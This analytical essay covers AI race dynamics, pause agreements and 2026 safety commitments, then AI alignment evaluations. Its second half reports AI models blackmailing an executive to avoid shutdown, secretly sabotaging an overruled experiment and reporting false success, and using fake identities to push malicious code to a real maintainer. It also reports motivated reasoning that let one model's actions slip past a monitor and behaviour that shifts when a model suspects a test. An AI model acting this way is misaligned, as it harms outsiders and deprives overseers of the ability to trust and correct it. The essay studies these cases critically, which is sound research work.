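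The teams must believe that the winner will pay, but a company with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore a court. Contracts with powerful AIs have the same enforcement problem.

### Rivals that can see each other stop

Teams in the original model choose a level of safety once, whereas real companies watch each other for years. But choosing repeatedly doesn't by itself make teams careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* describes an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain it.

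Whether rivals can respond in time matters more. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good, with a risk of disaster that depends on how advanced the leader is. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. At that point, a firm left alone in the race would rather stop too, so either firm can stop first and count on the other to follow. The firms may race until disaster if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if neither trusts the other to act rationally.

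This reverses the earlier result about information. In the one-decision model, a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide which precautions to skip. When rivals can respond, the same knowledge lets each of them stop without being left behind. But faster detection isn't always better, because when trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

The result also requires firms to prefer stopping if their rivals stop. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" in January 2026 when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* makes a similar argument about rival countries. It rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever the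 other side does, because racing brings serious risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms race when the risk from getting ahead of safety research is low, and keep pace with that research when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

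For example, suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and slowing to the pace of safety research would halve that growth. Because restraint lowers growth by five percentage points, both firms gain from it only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. If the risk were 4%, they would race, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be about one in three. The firms in this example count only their own lost profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

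Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their most capable systems, because a company can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### One company's restraint or a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one company holding back alone with all companies following a common rule. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The rule that would be best for the companies as a group lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. If only one company adopts that rule, the risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three adopt it.

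The 75% figure is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. The best rule is close to a halt, with 0.06% of computing power going to capability research. A rule that delayed the end of the period by at most a year would leave a 47% risk. The comparison between one company and all three is more useful than the risk levels themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single company acting alone, because a believable promise to slow down should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's analysis the rivals do slow down, but they only cut the share of their computing power going to capability research from 50% to 35%.

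Some rules work by changing who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions move faster but bear the risk themselves. Liability law could similarly make developers bear the risk of accidents after which someone can still sue, but not the risk of extinction.

### Agreements that wear out

A national law doesn't bind foreign companies, so the race could continue between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which two countries check on each other. Both stop advancing their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance if it secretly resumed.

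In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. The less time the countries have to respond to cheating, the more monitoring they need to deter it. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

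A model that added a treaty but held computing power fixed would miss this. Adding the treaty relaxes the assumption of fixed institutions, but whether the treaty lasts depends on the assumption of a static environment. Countries could help it last by also limiting new chips or by checking each other faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* argues that near-real-time checks would make agreements more stable, because a country that broke one might have only hours to gain a decisive lead.

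### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Race models usually leave out new institutions without comment, but Nick Bostrom mentions them explicitly in his vulnerable world hypothesis. It states that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade.

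Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No global body can reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that some would cause great destruction if they could. The cases Bostrom has in mind include dangerous races, such as an arms race in which whoever strikes first gains a decisive advantage.

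Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. If, for illustration, each of 100 inventions had a 1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one would be 63%. If institutions made nine in ten of these technologies harmless, the chance of destruction would fall to about 10%.

Pointing out that institutions can change therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, which already makes an exception for a world that has changed enough. The dispute is about whether the world will change in time and what harm the change might do, since a state able to watch everyone could also oppress them. The urn is less realistic because it treats the danger of each invention as fixed. A vaccine can make a later virus less dangerous, so the order of the draws matters.

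### Slow adoption or slow institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that institutions will have time to adapt. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and working methods around it. Slow adoption would give companies and regulators time to learn from smaller failures. Narayanan and Kapoor see careless competition as an old problem that regulators can handle industry by industry.

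The opposing view is that AI improves faster than institutions can respond. Amodei relied on this view in September 2026 when he called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

The two views are partly about different things. The race models describe developers, who can use a new AI for research immediately, though hospitals may take years to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere does little to protect people from an accident inside a laboratory, but it limits how many systems a misaligned AI could control.

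### Promises and requests in 2026

Governments and companies did respond during 2026, mostly with promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

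The White House and major AI developers have reached safety commitments described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers this path to self-regulation a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

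The promises were given deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January. Deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but they don't create a penalty for breaking them.

The 9 November Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories reaffirm a "common responsibility" to build safe AI. The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* counted six countries and ten companies among them, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious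 incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cited in a November statement calling the company unsafe, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The decision fits Gan's finding that a company slowing down alone gives up much of its chance at the prize and removes only part of the risk. But if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about credible commitments, Anthropic's decision may also have given rivals less reason to slow down.

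Other people asked for rules. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That month, the heads of other leading American AI companies also supported Amodei's call.

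In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A fixed wait would slow a fast race proportionally more than a slow one. If each new generation of AI takes six months to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would quadruple it. Amodei's proposal would therefore have the most effect when overseers have the least time, provided that foreign rivals did not overtake the companies it covered.

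### Binding rules and changed behaviour

None of these promises and proposals had become a binding limit on development by early December, and a government has its own reasons not to impose one. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order in May because he did not want to interfere with America's lead over China. The order he signed in June made the review of new models voluntary. According to PPC Land, it also gave the government 30 days for each review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, after industry objected. Race models that treat regulation as an outside force leave out the possibility that the government writing the rules sees itself as one of the racers.

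What companies do is harder to measure than what they promise, but there is little sign that development slowed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The estimate covers the period up to October 2026, which includes time after Amodei's call. Companies did take some precautions that no law required. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that others could fix their software first. This delayed a release but may not have delayed research on the next model.

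The accord could reduce risk without slowing any company. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The benefit would be larger if the companies didn't use some of the extra safety to race faster. Gan did not model how well audits work, and an auditor whose objections delayed a release could reduce both risk and speed.

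The response was quick by government standards, with only five months between the July letter and the deadline for hiring auditors. The assumption that institutions stay fixed was therefore false in 2026. But the incentive to race survived the changes, and at the rate METR reports, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of about 2.6 in five months. This favours the view that institutions are too slow for what happens inside the leading companies. It is much weaker evidence about hospitals, banks and schools, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow.

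A company postponing a training run because an auditor objected would be better evidence of change. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors.

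## Experiments on AI behaviour: scripted tests and open settings

Much of the evidence about how an AI behaves comes from tests set in an invented world. The test's writer decides who exists in that world, what the AI can find out and what it can do. The test is therefore a closed world, and its result can depend as much on the options the writer included as on the AI.

### One inbox and one secret

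The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In its main scenario, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI monitors email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It learns from the inbox that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. A newer system is due to replace it. The AI can read and send messages but do little else.

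Anthropic gave versions of this scenario to sixteen models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

In a variant, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may therefore behave better. But the comparison was not controlled, because the model itself sorted the runs, and whatever made some of them look real may also have made blackmail look more promising.

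### What a short list of options does

Restricting a model to a closed list of options can inflate its measured rate of bad behaviour even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose a model facing shutdown would argue its case in 60% of runs, accept the decision in 30%, ask another person for help in 8% and resort to blackmail in 2%. The table shows how these rates change as the test designer removes options, if the model keeps choosing among the remaining ones in the same proportions.

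| What the scenario allows | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| All four responses | 2% |
| Only acceptance or blackmail | 6% |
| Only acceptance or blackmail, with instructions that make acceptance a tenth as likely | 40% |

The blackmail study was closer to the last row of the table than to the first. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that, according to the study's own supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

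An affair and a planned shutdown in a small inbox look like the start of a story, so the model may also have acted out the ending such a story usually has. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think roughly this happened. In their account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act through tools it fell back on what it had learned from other text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

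A short list can also hide bad behaviour. A model that would never blackmail anyone but would secretly alter its colleagues' work gets a perfect score at Summit Bridge, where there is no work to alter. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models more options. In one scenario, the AI is the main research agent on a project at an AI company, and the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment. The AI can edit files, run jobs and write to colleagues.

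Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It told the team in eight of those runs and hid what it had done in the other eleven, once making the experiment ineffective and then reporting success. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven, always openly. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. A test that recorded only whether the model obeyed would have grouped Gemini with Claude Opus 4.6, even though secret sabotage is much harder to correct than open refusal.

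Twenty runs can't rule out rare behaviour. A model that sabotaged 10% of such experiments would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without sabotage. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would produce a failure.

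### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compare research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as a sign of real grammar. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his team's sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs systematically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the field soon disappeared.

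Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming repeat several of these mistakes. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies have no hypothesis or control condition, and nobody has a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers also describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when simpler explanations are possible. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher, not the model, suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

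They also suggest a control in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. The model may waver between the two, and nobody would find this alarming. If a model wavers in the same way between finishing its maths problems and shutting itself down, a researcher may report that it resists shutdown. Running both versions would show how much of the result comes from conflicting instructions and how much from the threat of shutdown.

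Some researchers reply that they never meant to measure how common the behaviour is. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of insider trading by an AI, in which the researchers treat their single example as an "existence proof". One case is enough to refute the claim that models never do such things, and rare behaviour matters when AI systems do a lot of work. If an AI did something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks and completed a million tasks a day, it would cause harm ten times a day.

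This reply works only if the situation could arise outside the test. A 96% rate of blackmail proves that the models can produce blackmail, which is worth knowing, but an AI in a real office has many more ways to respond to bad news. In a remark reposted by Willison (2026), a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The figure serves that purpose well, but readers can easily mistake proof that blackmail is possible for a forecast of how often it will happen.

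### A test with the internet switched on

In April 2026, AISI published its own scripted test, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed four leading models in a simulated AI company as coding assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. Some scenarios included a threat of replacement. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage.

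Three months later, AISI saw something worse in a test of how well models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, not of their conduct. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the test within about an hour.

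Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found ten in which an AI acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the AIs' actions caused real-world harm, though it said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

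Nobody had listed deceiving a stranger among the AI's possible actions, so the complaint that the test's designers scripted the bad behaviour doesn't apply. The open setting also included people who could respond, such as the maintainer who rejected the code. Summit Bridge has no one in an equivalent role, which is one reason a rate of attempts is weak evidence about a rate of harm.

But the test was less open than it looks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. This accidentally recreated the conditions of the blackmail study, which had closed off the AI's other options. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had what it needed. The testers also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. Given the internet access and the missing filters, Willison found it "entirely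 unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Such attacks may be unsurprising from a system built only to complete tasks, but Anthropic had also trained Mythos 5 to avoid harming people, and the incident shows that this training could fail.

### Replaying the incident

It was unclear whether Mythos 5 had understood that the maintainer was a real person. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues returned the model to the point just before it submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

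Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) But with about four additions, when the researchers asked it directly, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A test made up of questions would therefore have given a reassuring result about a model that continued the attack.

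A direct order worked much better than information. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still a poor record for an explicit prohibition, but the improvement suggests that the model's behaviour depended far more on its instructions than on who would be hurt.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. Only three models showed a clear gap when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real.

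### An AI's own closed-world assumption

Mythos 5 often justified itself by saying that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of argument for this claim that they considered clearly invalid. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have planted the maintainer as a way in. In 17%, it argued that no responsible designer would let it attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

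The AI made a closed-world assumption. It treated the exercise as a complete description of the world, so anyone it came across had to be part of the exercise. Its argument for attacking fails without this assumption.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because all the invalid arguments favoured carrying on. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they know little about how the developers trained the models. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices.

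In practice, a monitor that reads such reasoning may wrongly accept it. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### Two kinds of suspicion

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never did.

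The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 mean different things. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might go further where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Those reasons are more reassuring, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

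An AI that suspects it is being tested for alignment may behave better than usual. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of runs and always behaves well in those runs, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Testers will record a misbehaviour rate of 4%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be close to 10%.

Suspecting that the surroundings are fake can have the opposite effect, because a model may think that attacking an imaginary person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% might overstate what it would do on the real internet. But models also sometimes mistake real surroundings for fake ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model doing real internal work reasoned that it was in a simulation, which would be 7,600 times in a million tasks. They therefore recommend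 taking bad behaviour in tests seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

On the same day, Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirms that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

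Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether later models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. AISI says its results can't separate the two explanations. That seems right, since training could have changed both the models' behaviour and their awareness of tests. A fairer test would compare the old and new models in situations that neither recognises as a test, but such situations become harder to create as models get better at recognising tests.

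### Nineteen cases out of how many?

Incidents during real use don't have the problem of artificial surroundings. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These cases are separate from the 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK test. Järviniemi and colleagues also point to incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

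The 19 cases don't give a rate, because the count doesn't come with the number of tasks in which such behaviour could have occurred. If OpenAI's agents had completed a million tasks, the rate would be about one in 53,000, but if they had completed a billion, it would be about one in 53 million. The count also includes only cases that somebody noticed and OpenAI chose to publish, so a company will look worse if it searches harder or discloses more.

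An incident rate can be wrong even when the total number of cases is known, because a search can miss incidents. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems, then a fourth that its first search had missed. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search.

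| Incidents found | What investigators searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (UK AISI) | 122 runs of one hacking challenge | 1 in 12 |
| 3 (Anthropic, first search) | About 141,000 records of hacking tests in which internet access seemed possible | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 (Anthropic, wider search) | About 481 million records of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 19 (OpenAI) | Not stated | Unknown |

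The rate is thousands of times lower in the third row than in the second because the wider search included many records of work in which an AI had little opportunity to attack anyone, not because Claude became that much safer. The best denominator for judging how an AI behaves when it has the opportunity would be the number of runs in which it was actually connected to the internet and had a reason to misuse the connection. The first row comes closest, but it covers one difficult challenge with the usual safeguards off.

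### When a good score doesn't transfer

Developers can train a model to pass a scripted test once they know what the test looks like. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, using invented dilemmas similar to the blackmail scenario. The model originally misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptation lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

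But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem.

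Less direct training worked better. In one set of examples, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on these examples matched the best result from the test-like examples with about 1/28 of the text, and also improved behaviour in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

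These results are encouraging, but the audits are simulations too. Anthropic says that methods of this kind, along with other changes, have substantially improved its models since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5, a later model, still attacked a real project during a long, difficult task on the open internet, so better behaviour across a range of simulated situations did not guarantee good behaviour there.

### From a test result to a forecast

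Suppose that AI systems carry out $N$ tasks, that a share $q_i$ of the tasks put the AI in situation $i$, and that it does something harmful in a fraction $r_i$ of those. The expected number of harmful acts is

$$N\sum_i q_i r_i.$$

A scripted test estimates $r_i$ for one situation but doesn't measure $q_i$. If one task in ten million resembled Summit Bridge, a billion tasks would include 100 such situations, and a model with a 96% rate would blackmail someone in about 96 of them. If no real workplace resembled it, the number would be zero. Training that cut the rate to 1% would prevent nearly all of those 96 cases, but if the effect didn't transfer to other situations, the other terms in the sum would not change.

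Open tests can reveal terms that nobody thought to include, as AISI's did, but they can't measure how large those terms are in ordinary use. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs, but its safeguards were off and the task sometimes seemed impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Replays help show what would change $r_i$. In this case, an explicit prohibition reduced it far more than information about the victim did, so clear limits in an AI's instructions are worth having even though they sometimes fail.

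Published incidents can come from any situation, including those no tester has imagined, but only if someone notices them. If OpenAI detected and published one case in ten, its 19 published cases would mean there were 190 in total. To turn the count into a rate, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the agents completed, how many of those gave them a chance to cause harm, and how thoroughly OpenAI searched the records.
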